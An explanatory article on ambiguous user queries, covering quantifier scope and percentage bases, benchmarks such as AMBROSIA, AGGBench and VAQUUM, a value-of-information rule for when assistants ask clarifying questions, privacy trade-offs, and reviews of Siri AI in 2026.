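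Linguists have proposed competing explanations for how the same few words come to have different bases. Ahn and Sauerland argue that the phrases have different structures. In "30 percent of the locals", "percent" combines first with "the locals", which supplies the base. In "30 percent locals", "30 percent" forms its own unit and the noun attaches to it separately, so "percent" still lacks a base. The number phrase then moves, in the sentence's underlying logical form, to a position where it applies to the whole sentence. Stress on "locals" brings to mind the alternatives, which here are the locals and non-locals the company hired. Together they make up everyone it hired, and this whole group becomes the base.

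This movement is inaudible in most of the languages, which makes it hard to verify, but Korean provides some visible evidence. When the subject marker follows "professor twenty percent", the sentence means that twenty percent of the professors came. When the marker follows "professor" and "twenty percent" is outside the marked phrase, the preferred meaning is that twenty percent of those who came were professors.

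Haoze Li's *Relative measurement and scope* starts from Mandarin and divides the phrase differently. It analyzes "30 percent locals" as containing a percentage and a silent counting word that means much the same as "many". In the ordinary reading, the percentage stays at the edge of its own phrase. In the reversed reading, the stressed noun moves and carries the percentage with it, so the percentage takes effect further out in the sentence. Li's evidence is that a Mandarin percentage phrase can take scope over "not" only in the ordinary reading, where a sentence can be about a particular 30 percent who were not hired.

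In both explanations, the percentage leaves its phrase in the reversed reading, and stress plays a role. Any satisfactory theory has to account for the negation pattern, but that pattern doesn't rule out two structures. Both accounts give an assistant the same base in these examples, and both rely on the small words and the stress, so an assistant has to preserve that evidence.

### Each photo, or all the photos together

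Words such as "each", "every" and "a" are quantifiers, and the part of a sentence that a quantifier governs is its scope. When a sentence has two quantifiers, it may be unclear which governs the other. "Someone is wearing a hat in every photo of people" can mean either of the following, where x is a person and p is a photo of people:

∃x ∀p: x wears a hat in p (one and the same person has a hat on in all of them)

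∀p ∃x: x wears a hat in p (each photo has someone in a hat, perhaps a different person each time)

For the album, the second reading is true and the first is false. Mia comes closest to making the first true, but she isn't in the adults' photo. Linguists call the first the surface reading, because the quantifiers take effect in the order they are spoken, and the second the inverse reading.

Questions have the same problem. "What percentage of people are wearing hats in each photo?" is most likely a request for separate figures of 100, 25 and 10 percent, but a user who phrases it loosely may expect one figure for all the photos together. "Who is wearing a hat in each photo?" may be a request for a list per photo, or for anyone who wears a hat in every photo, and in this case nobody does.

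In *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata (2024) tested whether language models notice such ambiguities when they translate a question into a database query. One example is "What activities does each gym offer?", asked of a database in which several gyms offer yoga. The user may want a list for each gym (the distributive reading) or the activities that the gyms have in common (the collective reading). A language model generated the 846 databases, and people wrote the 1,277 ambiguous questions and a clear wording of each interpretation.

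The benchmark covers two more types of ambiguity. In "screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire contract", the contract may apply to both groups or only to the editors. The remaining questions use a general term, such as "banking institution", where the database distinguishes banks from branches.

The models were told that questions might be ambiguous and were asked to write a query for every interpretation. Recall is the share of the correct queries that a model produced.

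| Model, from 2024 | Recall, ambiguous questions (%) | Recall, clear questions (%) | All interpretations found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 31 | 65 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 63 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27 | 62 | 0.5 |

These overall scores are themselves pooled, so a question with three interpretations carries more weight than one with two.

The results for scope show the problem most clearly. When the wording was clear, Llama 3 70B wrote the right query 90 percent of the time, so it could write queries for both interpretations. On the ambiguous wording, its recall was 42 percent, while a model that always gave one correct interpretation out of two would have a recall of 50 percent. Llama found both interpretations for only 3 percent of the questions. When it found at least one, 84 percent of its correct queries were distributive. Saparina and Lapata note that this bias agrees with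 earlier tests of scope by Kamath and colleagues, also from 2024.

Adding a worked example to the prompt helped only slightly, raising the share of questions for which GPT-4o found every interpretation from 0.4 to 4.5 percent. All these models have since been superseded, and the scores can't show how often a current one would notice the ambiguity. The pattern is still a useful warning to anyone testing an assistant that a model may be able to compute a reading and never mention it.

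The same thing happened with smaller models in a test of pronouns. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) tested three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on sentences such as one where someone attaches an engine to a boxcar and sends "it" to London. People tend to read "it" as the train the two now form. In the paper's illustration, a model asked to list every possible referent gives only the engine, but accepts that "it" could be the train once the question suggests it. The three models had trouble recognising ambiguity without such hints.

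It is also unclear whether models prefer the same readings as people do. In *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, Fang, Li and Cong (2025) paired sentences with short stories that fit one reading or the other, and measured how unlikely each sentence was under each model after each story. They compared the results with human ratings from an earlier study. Previous work by Kamath and colleagues had covered only "every … a" sentences, and this study added the opposite order.

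In English, six of the seven models significantly favoured the surface reading of "Every child climbed a tree", in which each child may have climbed a different tree, as people do. People also prefer the surface reading of "A child climbed every tree", in which one child climbed all the trees. But four of the models significantly preferred the inverse reading, in which different children climbed different trees, and the other three showed no clear preference.

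The models are old and small, from BERT and GPT-2 to versions of Llama with 7 billion parameters. The method also has a weakness, because the surface story makes both readings true. If one child climbed every tree, then every tree had a child who climbed it. The two stories also use different words, which may change how predictable the sentence is for reasons unrelated to scope. *Semantic Capacity in Language Learners and LLMs*, a conference version from May 2026, reports the same general preference for surface readings. It also found that models' interpretations shifted when they took on the persona of an English, Chinese or bilingual speaker. If a persona alone can shift the interpretation, a model's preferred reading is a poor guide to what a particular user meant.

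### Seven ways for a count to be ambiguous

The most complete list of these problems comes from research on text collections. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AGGBench, a benchmark of questions such as "How many datasets are used for multi-hop question answering?", which require the system to find every relevant passage in a set of research papers. The paper groups seven sources of ambiguity into three classes: boundaries (A), sentence structure (B) and the things to be counted (C). For most of the sources, it gives an example with two possible totals, and nearly all of them have a counterpart in a photo library.

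| Class | What is unclear | Example and possible totals | Counterpart in photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Where a vague adjective stops applying | "High-impact" authors: 11 or 43 | People in "big" hats |
| A | How far back or how far away | Stores opened "near HQ recently": 8 or 47 | "Recent" photos |
| B | The scope of "not" or a quantifier | Staff who "did not complete at least three" courses: 189 or 37 | People "not wearing a hat in every photo" |
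| B | What a modifier belongs to | Papers "on climate change in Europe": 18 or 64 | "Men and women in hats" |
| C | The unit to count | "Experiments", by paper or by section: 52 or 136 | People, appearances or photos |
| C | When two items are the same | Chemical compounds with several names: 7,900 or 10,200 | One guest in three photos |
| C | What a rare label covers | "Official songs" from *Ave Mujica* | Whether a fascinator is a hat |

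The courses example is easy to misread. An employee who finished two of four courses has completed fewer than three, so the first total includes that person. The second total counts only people who left at least three courses unfinished, so it excludes this employee, who left two.

Zhu and colleagues then tested four models on identifying the type of ambiguity in 492 questions. The models identified class A more accurately than class B. For ambiguous scope, the F1 score was 92 for DeepSeek-R1, 81 for Qwen3 32B, 79 for GPT-4o mini and 45 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Recent" and "high-impact" are single words that a model can learn to recognize, while ambiguous scope depends on how several words combine.

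The test excludes class C because such questions were relatively rare. For photos, class C matters most, because almost any request to count people in an album doesn't specify the unit or how to treat repeat appearances. The benchmark therefore describes the hats problem exactly but doesn't measure how often models detect it.

In another experiment, one model asked a clarifying question and rewrote the query, a second model played the user, and human annotators judged the result. Requiring the first model to classify the ambiguity by type before asking raised the share of correct rewrites from 70 to 80 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and from 45 to 67 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

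AGGBench also measures evidence recall, and the results show that a count can look better than the search that produced it. The full collection has 16,294 passages, about 1 percent of which are relevant to any of the questions. Zhu and colleagues compared existing systems with their own, DFA, which resolves ambiguities, filters the passages in several rounds, then merges duplicates and counts. DFA saves the passages it filters out, so it can return to an earlier stage if a filter proves too strict.

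| System | Evidence recall (%) | Average error, as a share of the right count (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini without search | 0 | 177 |
| Basic search, top results only | 0.8 | 53 |
| HippoRAG, search over a graph of extracted facts | 9 | 46 |
| Team of search agents | 4 | 189 |
| DFA | 21 | 86 |
| DFA with Gemini 3 Flash | 49 | 73 |

All the systems except the last used GPT-4o mini. Basic search found less than 1 percent of the evidence, yet its counts were closer to the correct totals on average than DFA's. More than half of the benchmark's questions have a correct total of five or fewer, so a system that finds almost no evidence and answers "two" will often be only slightly off. DFA finds far more evidence but can also count things that don't belong, and a few large overcounts raise its average error.

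A tester therefore needs both scores, because a system that guesses well on small totals will fail on an album with 200 guests.

How much evidence a system finds depends heavily on how the documents are written. LightRAG, another graph-based search system, found 3 percent of the evidence on AGGBench but 87 percent on a second test, for which a program had turned database tables into text using fixed templates. Templates describe every record in the same words, while researchers describe the same thing in many ways. A photo library resembles the template-generated text only if a program has already checked every photo for the same attributes, including hats.

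### When the answer is "few" or "many"

Users don't always want a number. They may ask "Are many people wearing hats?", and an assistant speaking to a driver may say "only a few" instead of reading out a percentage. "Many" and "a few" are vague about quantity in the way that "recent" is vague about time.

In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) collected 20,300 judgments about 1,089 photos that each showed between 2 and 100 objects of one kind. The 203 participants used a slider to rate the accuracy of statements such as "There are many horses in the image". Each statement used "few", "a few", "some", "many", "a lot of" or no quantity word.

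As the number of objects rose, ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose together, and ratings for "few" and "a few" fell. The number mattered most, but the area the objects filled in the photo and their usual real-life size had small effects too. A statistical model with all these factors, plus differences between participants and types of object, explained only half of the variation in the ratings. Expectations may account for some of the rest. Wong and colleagues suggest that no one would consider twenty people at a conference many, but twenty toddlers there might seem like many. By the same logic, four hats among ten guests could be many at an indoor dinner and few on a beach.

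They then compared five vision-language models from 2023 and 2024 with the human ratings. One test measured how likely each model was to produce each statement when asked about the amount. LLaVA-OneVision's probabilities matched the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.52 for "many" and 0.30 for "few", where 1 would be perfect agreement. InstructBLIP and Molmo hardly distinguished between the quantity words.

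When Wong and colleagues asked the models to rate the statements from 0 to 100, two models mostly failed to give a number. The others chose scores close to 0 or 100, as though the words had sharp boundaries. They rarely accepted "few" for any photo, but accepted "some" regardless of the number of objects, perhaps because they took it to mean "at least one". Their ratings were largely unrelated to how likely the same models were to produce the statements. An assistant built on such a model might call the hats "few" in one reply, then say no when the user asks "So only a few?" Newer models may be more consistent, but this test hasn't shown that they are.

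VAQUUM also leaves out the proportional reading, which is the one that matters for a percentage. "Many of the people are wearing hats" depends on the share of people wearing hats, whereas "there are many hats" depends on the number of hats. If fifty of a thousand guests are wearing hats, there are many hats, but few of the guests are wearing one. "Many" and "few" can also have their base reversed, as "percent" can, and Ahn and Sauerland know of no language that marks this reversal of "many" and "few" in the form of the words. A reply such as "four of the ten guests" takes hardly longer to say than "quite a few people" and gives the user both the share and the base.

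## Choosing between answering and asking

The hats question and "Where was the last gas station?" can each have six different answers. When context doesn't single out one reading, an assistant has four options. The table shows what each might sound like on the route described earlier, where the car passed a station 10 km ago and refuelled 80 km ago.

| Option | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Answer the likeliest reading | "Ten kilometres back." |
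| Answer and state the assumption | "The last one you passed was ten kilometres back." |
| Give several answers | "You passed one ten kilometres back, and you last filled up eighty kilometres back." |
| Ask | "Do you mean the last one you passed, or the last one where you filled up?" |

The bare answer is the quickest, but it doesn't show which station it is about. Stating the assumption takes six more words and lets the driver notice a mistake.

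The longer options take more time and attention in speech than on a screen. On a screen, a small label such as "past 7 days" can show an assumption and takes almost no time to read, and a user can skip to the relevant line of a list. A listener has to hear the items in order and remember the early ones. At about 150 words a minute, describing all six stations in a dozen words each would take almost half a minute, during which a car at 120 km/h travels nearly a kilometre.

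When an assistant asks a question aloud, the user also has to speak again, perhaps in public. In *SpeechLess*, Kim, Jadeja and colleagues (2026) had eight people wear Meta's Ray-Ban glasses for a week. Participants avoided talking to the assistant in places such as libraries and lectures, and some disliked having to say every request aloud. The researchers then built an assistant that accepts a single word, such as "bus?", and fills in the rest from the user's earlier requests in similar situations. When its guess is uncertain, it shows the guess with a reason, and the user can confirm with a button.

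### The decision rule

An assistant should ask when the expected loss from its best guess is greater than the cost of asking plus the loss it still expects after the reply:

(1 − p) × L > c + r

An assistant should ask a clarifying question when guessing has a higher expected loss than asking. The expected loss from guessing is the probability that the best guess is wrong times the loss if it is wrong. The expected loss from asking is the penalty for asking plus any expected loss that remains after the reply. Suppose the best guess is 70 percent likely to be right, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, asking has a penalty of 0.2, and the reply removes all doubt. Guessing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so the assistant should ask.

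Now suppose the user can easily correct a wrong answer, which lowers its loss to 0.5. The expected loss from guessing falls to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the assistant should answer, even though the probabilities haven't changed. With a loss of 1, asking is worthwhile if the best guess is less than 80 percent likely to be right, and with a loss of 0.5, only if it is less than 60 percent likely.

Stating an assumption can produce this change by itself. If it makes a hidden error easy to notice and correct, it halves the expected loss in the example, from 0.3 to 0.15. Answering with a stated assumption is then better than asking, as long as the extra words add less than 0.05 to the user's loss.

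The idea of weighing whether to ask a question is older than language models. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces it partly to design principles by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, which call for considering uncertainty about a user's goals and using dialogue to resolve it when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this rule to each question an assistant might ask. The assistant considers the possible replies, estimates the value of the best action after each, and averages those values. It then subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. If the result isn't positive for any question, the assistant acts without asking.

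Under this rule, a question has no value if the reply can't change what the assistant does. If only one photo shows people, asking whether to count guests or appearances would waste time, because both give the same percentage.

The best guess can also be a less likely reading. Suppose a user says "Delete my recent photos", which has a 70 percent chance of meaning the past week's photos and a 30 percent chance of meaning only today's. Deleting too many photos has a loss of 10, while deleting too few has a loss of 0.5. Deleting the whole week's photos therefore has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and deleting only today's has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Deleting only today's photos is the better guess, but asking is better than either because its expected loss is 0.2.

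In speech, asking rarely removes all risk of error, because the assistant can mishear the reply too. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) gives examples in which a system asks someone to repeat a few words and then gets those wrong as well. In *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), a spoken dialogue system made 141 clarification attempts with a simulated user, and GPT-5.2 judged about 60 percent of them both natural and effective.

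If a question resolves the ambiguity only 60 percent of the time and the assistant otherwise falls back on its guess, the remaining loss in the original example is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The total loss from asking is then 0.32, slightly more than the 0.30 from guessing. A question may therefore not be worth asking in a noisy car even if it would be in text.

### When people ask

People roughly follow the rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people choose a reply to questions such as "What drinks do you have?" The bar had four or eight drinks, half cocktails and half soft drinks. The customer either almost certainly wanted one kind or was equally likely to want either. Uncertainty made participants more likely to ask what the customer wanted when there were eight drinks, and more likely to list everything when there were four. The same reasoning supports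 listing two gas stations in one answer, but not six.

In a second experiment, participants rated how likely they were to respond in various ways to instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" When the kitchen had two cabinets instead of one, the rating for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100. A third cabinet made no further difference. Participants were also more inclined to ask when a mistake would have worse consequences, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, but this effect was much smaller.

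Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the drinks results with expected regret, the difference between what someone can expect from their best action now and what they could achieve with full information. In the simple case above, it equals (1 − p) × L. Their model turns it into a probability of asking:

P(ask) = 1 / [1 + exp(−τ × (expected regret − c))]

Here c is the expected regret at which asking and acting are equally likely, and τ sets how sharply people switch between them. With c at 0.2 and τ at 5, a person with an expected regret of 0.3 asks 62 percent of the time, and one with an expected regret of 0.15 asks 44 percent of the time. Under a strict decision rule, the first person would always ask and the second never would.

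People working together seem to ask even less often about what words refer to. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations from a Minecraft building task in which an "architect" who can see the target structure tells a "builder" where to put coloured blocks. Builders and architects asked many questions, including 182 labelled as clarifications in the dataset, but only one came near an ambiguous "this", "that" or similar expression.

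Many of those expressions needed no clarification. When an architect says "that's perfect", it hardly matters whether "that" means the last block or the whole tower. Builders asked about missing details, such as the colour of the next blocks, and often acted first and then asked "like that?" Acting first makes sense in Minecraft, where misplaced blocks are easy to remove, but it sometimes wasted effort. One builder guessed what "the previous one" meant, put blocks in the wrong place and had to redo the work.

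Given the same conversations, some language models asked about the ambiguous expression itself. Llama 3.3 70B asked five relevant questions about ambiguous references to objects in the scene, DeepSeek-R1 8B asked three, and the human participants asked none. The comparison favours the models because their instructions for playing the builder required them to ask a question if anything was potentially unclear. The counts are also very small, the models are old, and the study didn't measure whether the questions would have helped.

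### When models ask

Without such instructions, the models of that period usually answered. In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) gave five models short conversations followed by a question such as "Why can it fly?" If the conversation mentioned a helicopter and a drum, "it" sensibly meant the helicopter. If the conversation also mentioned an owl, "it" could mean the helicopter or the owl. A reply to the ambiguous version counted as correct if it covered both, hedged between possible meanings, or asked which one the user meant.

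All the models were right more than 90 percent of the time on the easy version in each of five languages. On the 227 harder examples, GPT-4o was right 81 percent of the time in English, while GPT-4o mini stayed below 13 percent in every language. On average, 78 percent of replies committed to an answer without hedging. Across languages, GPT-4o asked for clarification less than 5 percent of the time and Qwen3-32B about 8 percent.

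Adding the instruction "Respond in simple language" raised the share of committed answers to 97 percent. With that instruction, the best model, DeepSeek v3, was right only 38 percent of the time. This may matter for voice assistants, whose developers have good reason to request short, simple replies that are easier to follow by ear. Such a request could also remove the words that show an answer rests on an assumption.

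Ellinger and Groh then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,388 pairs of better and worse replies, all about things that fly. On the harder questions about other properties, the model's score rose from 13 to 96 percent. It asked for clarification 60 percent of the time, hedged 36 percent of the time and committed to an answer only 4 percent of the time. The result shows that a small amount of training can change this behavior. But the score counts every clarifying question as correct, with no penalty for the extra turn, so a model that responded to every request by asking what the user meant would score 100 percent.

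*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that considers the burden on the user when deciding whether to ask a question. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each possible question, REVOIR simulates the user's reply, estimates how good its next action would be, and subtracts a penalty for making the user read and answer the question. It evaluates acting at once in the same way, including the chance that the user will correct the result. It asks only if asking scores higher.

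In a test on ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, methods that asked clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty gave answers almost as good as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Reducing uncertainty is a poor goal in itself because some uncertainty has no effect on the answer.

In the other test, an assistant prepared meals in a simulated home for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. Part of that lead came from examples of other users' preferences in its prompt. Without them, it roughly matched the assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

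When users simulated by language models could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often answered first and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods compared. This is the same switch as in the worked example, but REVOIR estimates the losses itself. A real driver, however, may not notice that an answer needs correcting.

More reasoning doesn't reliably lead to better decisions about asking. In Madge and colleagues' Minecraft test, prompting Llama 2 to think step by step raised the number of questions from 276 to 303. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, in an ordinary agent, asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above low. They suggest that the model spent the extra reasoning on writing a better answer. The Minecraft test told the model to ask when unsure, which may explain much of the difference.

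### Detecting and rewriting underspecified questions

Before an assistant can weigh the drawbacks of asking a question, it has to notice that the user's query is missing something. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, sort underspecified questions into four classes. These classes apply to questions of any kind, whereas AGGBench's list covers ambiguities in counting. The three queries followed here fit the four classes fairly well.

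| What is undetermined | Example | Closest match here |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary component | "What's the capital?", with no country | Which album the hats question is about |
| A word or reference | "The Giants", a football or a baseball team | Which station "the last gas station" picks out |
| Perspective or level of detail | When the First World War broke out, politically or militarily | Whether "people" means guests or appearances |
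| A standard or preference | The "best" smartwatches | How far back "recent" goes |

Huang and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to look for underspecified questions in samples from four datasets often used to test question answering. It marked 15.9 percent of the questions in TriviaQA as underspecified and 53.4 percent in FRAMES, with Natural Questions and HotpotQA in between. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse on the marked questions in every dataset. Some of their errors therefore probably came from interpreting a question differently than its writer intended, rather than from a lack of knowledge.

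The percentages are rough, because Qwen3-4B agreed with existing labels on only 71 percent of 855 test questions, and on 77 percent of a smaller set that an expert had checked. The datasets also include no information about the user, location or screen, so "Show me recent photos" would count as underspecified, although a phone can often supply the missing context.

The researchers then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the marked questions to make them complete, and each model answered the questions the other had rewritten. The scores below measure how closely the wording of an answer matches the expected answer.

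| F1 score (%) | GPT-4o, original questions | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 57.3 | 38.8 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 | 51.8 | 41.2 | 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 | 83.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 | 41.6 | 37.1 | 46.5 |

Rewriting helped in seven of the eight comparisons, but the gains would probably be smaller in an assistant, because the rewriting model received the expected answer and could use the reading that led to it. Its rewrites may also have included hints that made the questions easier. Huang and colleagues therefore present the results as an upper bound.

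The question in the paper's title shows how much the answer can help. The rewritten version asks which club in the English Premier League had the highest revenue. But in English football, "the Championship" is the division below the Premier League. A rewriter that had only the words of the question might reasonably have chosen that division and received a different answer.

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) requires a good rewrite to have exactly one answer and to keep the meaning of the original. "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" doesn't specify which adaptation. Adding "the 1967 animated film" meets both requirements, but a question about who voiced Mowgli in that film meets only the first. Rewriting the hats question as "What percentage of the wedding photos show a hat?" fails in the same way, because the new question is clear but is about photos instead of people.

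### More questions or better defaults

The main argument for asking more often is that a model's default interpretation may reflect its training data instead of the user. *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025) describes asking Llama 3.3 70B "When did we become a unified country?" The model assumed that "we" meant the United States. Most users elsewhere would spot that mistake at once, but they are less likely to notice one when the subject is unfamiliar or the answer is a percentage they can't check.

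In *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid*, Chen, Zi and colleagues (2026) argue that safety training also tends to overlook unstated context, and that this makes models less reliable at recognising harmful implications.

Asking has a less obvious drawback, which Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured in *Is That Clear?* They had 180 people use a chat assistant for decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person then received one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each failed to meet one. For example, a recommendation might include the professional installation someone wanted but miss the deadline for it.

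The people who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered than in a part that none had. Being asked about the installation evidently made people less careful about the rest of the installation plan.

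The same group received both the questions and the more personal answers that followed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also used text, so the effect in speech is unknown. Still, with the hats question, an assistant could ask whether to count each guest once, the user could say yes, and the resulting figure would sound reliable even if half the photos came from another wedding. In the decision rule, this would raise the loss after the reply, because the user would be less likely to catch any remaining error.

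Defaults are easier to justify when the assistant only has to look something up. A user who gets the wrong grid of photos loses a few seconds, and the assistant can make clear what it counted without asking a question first, as in "Four of the ten guests wear a hat in at least one photo." The assistant should base the default on the user's own situation where possible and state any assumption that could change the answer.

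Asking makes more sense than answering when an action would be hard to undo, or when the user couldn't recognise a wrong answer even if the assistant stated its assumption. If the user says "Send my recent photos to Tom", the assistant can offer its best guess by asking "The 400 from the wedding?", which the user can confirm with one word.

A question is also more worthwhile if the assistant can reuse the answer. A user who explains once that "last week" starts on a Sunday shouldn't have to explain it again. If a wrong guess has an expected loss of 0.15 and the user never notices the error, two such guesses have a total expected loss of 0.30, compared with 0.20 for asking once and remembering the answer. Remembering is riskier for "recent", because the right time window changes with the situation.

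### The privacy cost of more context

An assistant can look for the missing context elsewhere instead of asking the user. A record of the car's stops would show where the driver last bought fuel, but it would also show where the driver has been every day. The decision rule can account for this by counting the loss of privacy, along with time and computing, as a downside of gathering context. Privacy loss is hard to quantify, and it also affects people who never made the request, such as passengers whose voices the assistant records.

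*Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Srivastava, Basu and colleagues, 2026) proposes CONCORD, a system in which always-listening assistants protect other speakers by recording only their owners. If Alice suggests meeting at Joe's Pizza and Bob says "Okay", Bob's assistant records only "Okay". It then tries to work out what is missing by using Bob's earlier words, location and calendar. If that fails, it asks Alice's assistant, which decides whether to share the information.

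CONCORD decides whether to share information, ask its owner first or withhold it based on how sensitive the information is and how close the two people seem to be. It infers closeness from the way they talk, such as whether they use titles, first names or endearments. It shares everything between intimates, but between professional contacts it asks the owner before sharing even harmless details and withholds anything more sensitive.

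In tests, CONCORD found 91 percent of the gaps that needed information from the other person. It shared information in 86 percent of the cases where sharing was appropriate and withheld it in 97 percent of those where it wasn't. Its voice check wrongly accepted 0.8 percent of the audio segments from other speakers.

These are good results for a prototype, but an assistant that handled 1,000 requests it should refuse would still reveal something in about 30 of them. A language model also wrote the two-speaker conversations in the main tests to contain the kinds of gaps the system looks for. People in real groups interrupt each other and refer to things that no assistant has stored. The rule for intimates also seems too permissive, since people hide surprise parties, medical results and plans to leave from those closest to them.

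CONCORD reduces the recording of other people's voices, but it still relies on a continuous record of the owner's speech, along with location and calendar data. That is a lot to collect for an occasional question about a gas station. Asking the driver "The one where you filled up?" takes a few seconds and reveals one fact, which the assistant can delete after answering.

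## What the assistants of late 2026 do and do not resolve

Apple's Siri AI can search a large store of personal data, so it gives some idea of how much extra context helps an assistant. Bhutani (2026) reports in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* that Siri AI handles simple requests on the phone, where it keeps its search index. For harder requests, it sends some of the indexed information to a larger model on a server. Apple says that its servers don't store the data and that nobody, including Apple, can access it.

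Apple released Siri AI with iOS 27 in September 2026, but reviewers had been using test versions since June. Most tried a few requests on their own devices and wrote up the most striking results. An assistant that gets a certain kind of request right half the time has a one in eight chance of getting three in a row right. These tests can therefore show that Siri AI can do something, or that it sometimes fails, but not how often it succeeds. They also reveal little about Amazon's Alexa+, camera glasses, or Google's Gemini in Maps and Photos, which draw on different data.

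The technology writer David Pogue ran a larger test, with 125 requests to the released version. Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, mentions "some surprising successes and a few failures", and thinks the failures show that Apple needs to connect Siri AI to more apps, including Health. Snell doesn't give a success rate. Even if Pogue had chosen the requests at random from everything people ask, the margin of error for that rate could be up to 9 percentage points either way.

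### Searching messages, emails and photos

Bhutani asked both Siri AI and Gemini to find a restaurant that an acquaintance had recommended in a text message, check whether it would be open at the weekend, and arrange lunch there. Siri AI, then in its first developer beta, found the message, looked up the opening hours and drafted an email. Gemini found the opening hours easily but didn't find the message, and it failed several times to find a test email about lunch. It had permission to read the messages, so its search evidently failed to return context it could access. This was one task in June, and both products may have changed since.

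A month later, Federico Viticci had much worse results with Siri AI. In MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, he wrote that personal context had "literally never worked" in his examples. Siri AI reliably found recent text messages but struggled with older material. Viticci asked when the MacStories team had taken time off the previous summer. Siri AI found only a general mention of a colleague's break, while ChatGPT Work found the weeks in about a minute.

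Some of the failures looked like valid answers. Siri AI returned an empty list for a folder that contained notes, and said a note had no links when it had one. It also cut short a list of overdue reminders, and when Viticci objected, it apologized and returned another shortened list. A user who didn't already know what the folder or list contained would have had no reason to object.

By September, Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, counted personal context among Siri AI's three main advantages over its competitors, which suggests that the feature had improved since the beta. He still considered Siri AI's underlying models weaker than theirs.

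Users of the released version report several successes. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, the podcaster podfeet (2026) asked Siri AI whether they had ever donated money to an app called Blip, and it found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to donate. In another test, podfeet asked when "my HomeView" would be delivered. The order was for two devices, for collection from a shop. Siri AI gave the collection time and listed both devices, so it matched the question to the right order despite the mistaken word "delivered".

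Photos of particular people are harder to find, because a photo records the time and usually the place, but not who is in it. *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026) logs 24 hours of requests to the released version, including one for the photo of Pogue with Tim Cook, Apple's former chief executive.

Siri AI replied that it couldn't find any, although it found photos of Pogue at Apple Park, the company's headquarters. Pogue explains that his library has no person labelled "Tim Cook". Mentioning the missing label would have been more useful, because it would have told him what to fix.

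### Follow-ups and things on the screen

Siri AI handled several short follow-ups correctly even in beta. Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better* describes asking it to turn on a 7:30 alarm and then asking what other alarms were set for around that time. Siri AI listed alarms for 7:33 and 7:36, and turned on both when told to "turn those on as well". To do this, it had to interpret the vague phrase "around that time" and link "those" to the two alarms in its own answer.

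Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* reports that the first developer beta found an event in a marketing email when the user asked about the weekend. It answered "what is that event?" with more details. When the user then asked "how about San Francisco?", it showed events there that weekend. It replaced the place and kept the rest of the request, much as CLARE handled "And last year?" in 1992.

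Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI* was less positive, finding that the beta "stumbles a lot with follow up questions", particularly compared with the fluent conversations possible with Gemini Live and Meta AI. A follow-up about alarms is probably easier than one in an open-ended conversation because it has only a few possible referents.

To answer requests about the screen, Siri AI sometimes has to combine what is displayed with other information. Viticci was looking at a route from Gaeta to Rome in Apple Maps when he typed that he didn't like "this route" because it went through too many mountains, and asked for a way to spend more time on the motorway. Siri AI suggested two other places to join the motorway, and one of them worked well for the trip.

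*4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* (Persaud, 2026) describes how Persaud opened a holiday booking email and asked the released version of Siri AI about the transfer to the airport. Siri AI found its answer in a group chat, where a friend had confirmed a free transfer. The email established which trip the question was about, and the chat supplied the missing fact. But the friend's message concerned the transfer from the airport to the resort, and Persaud had asked about the other direction. The mismatch may just be loose wording in the article, but a message that answers a slightly different question can easily look like the answer.

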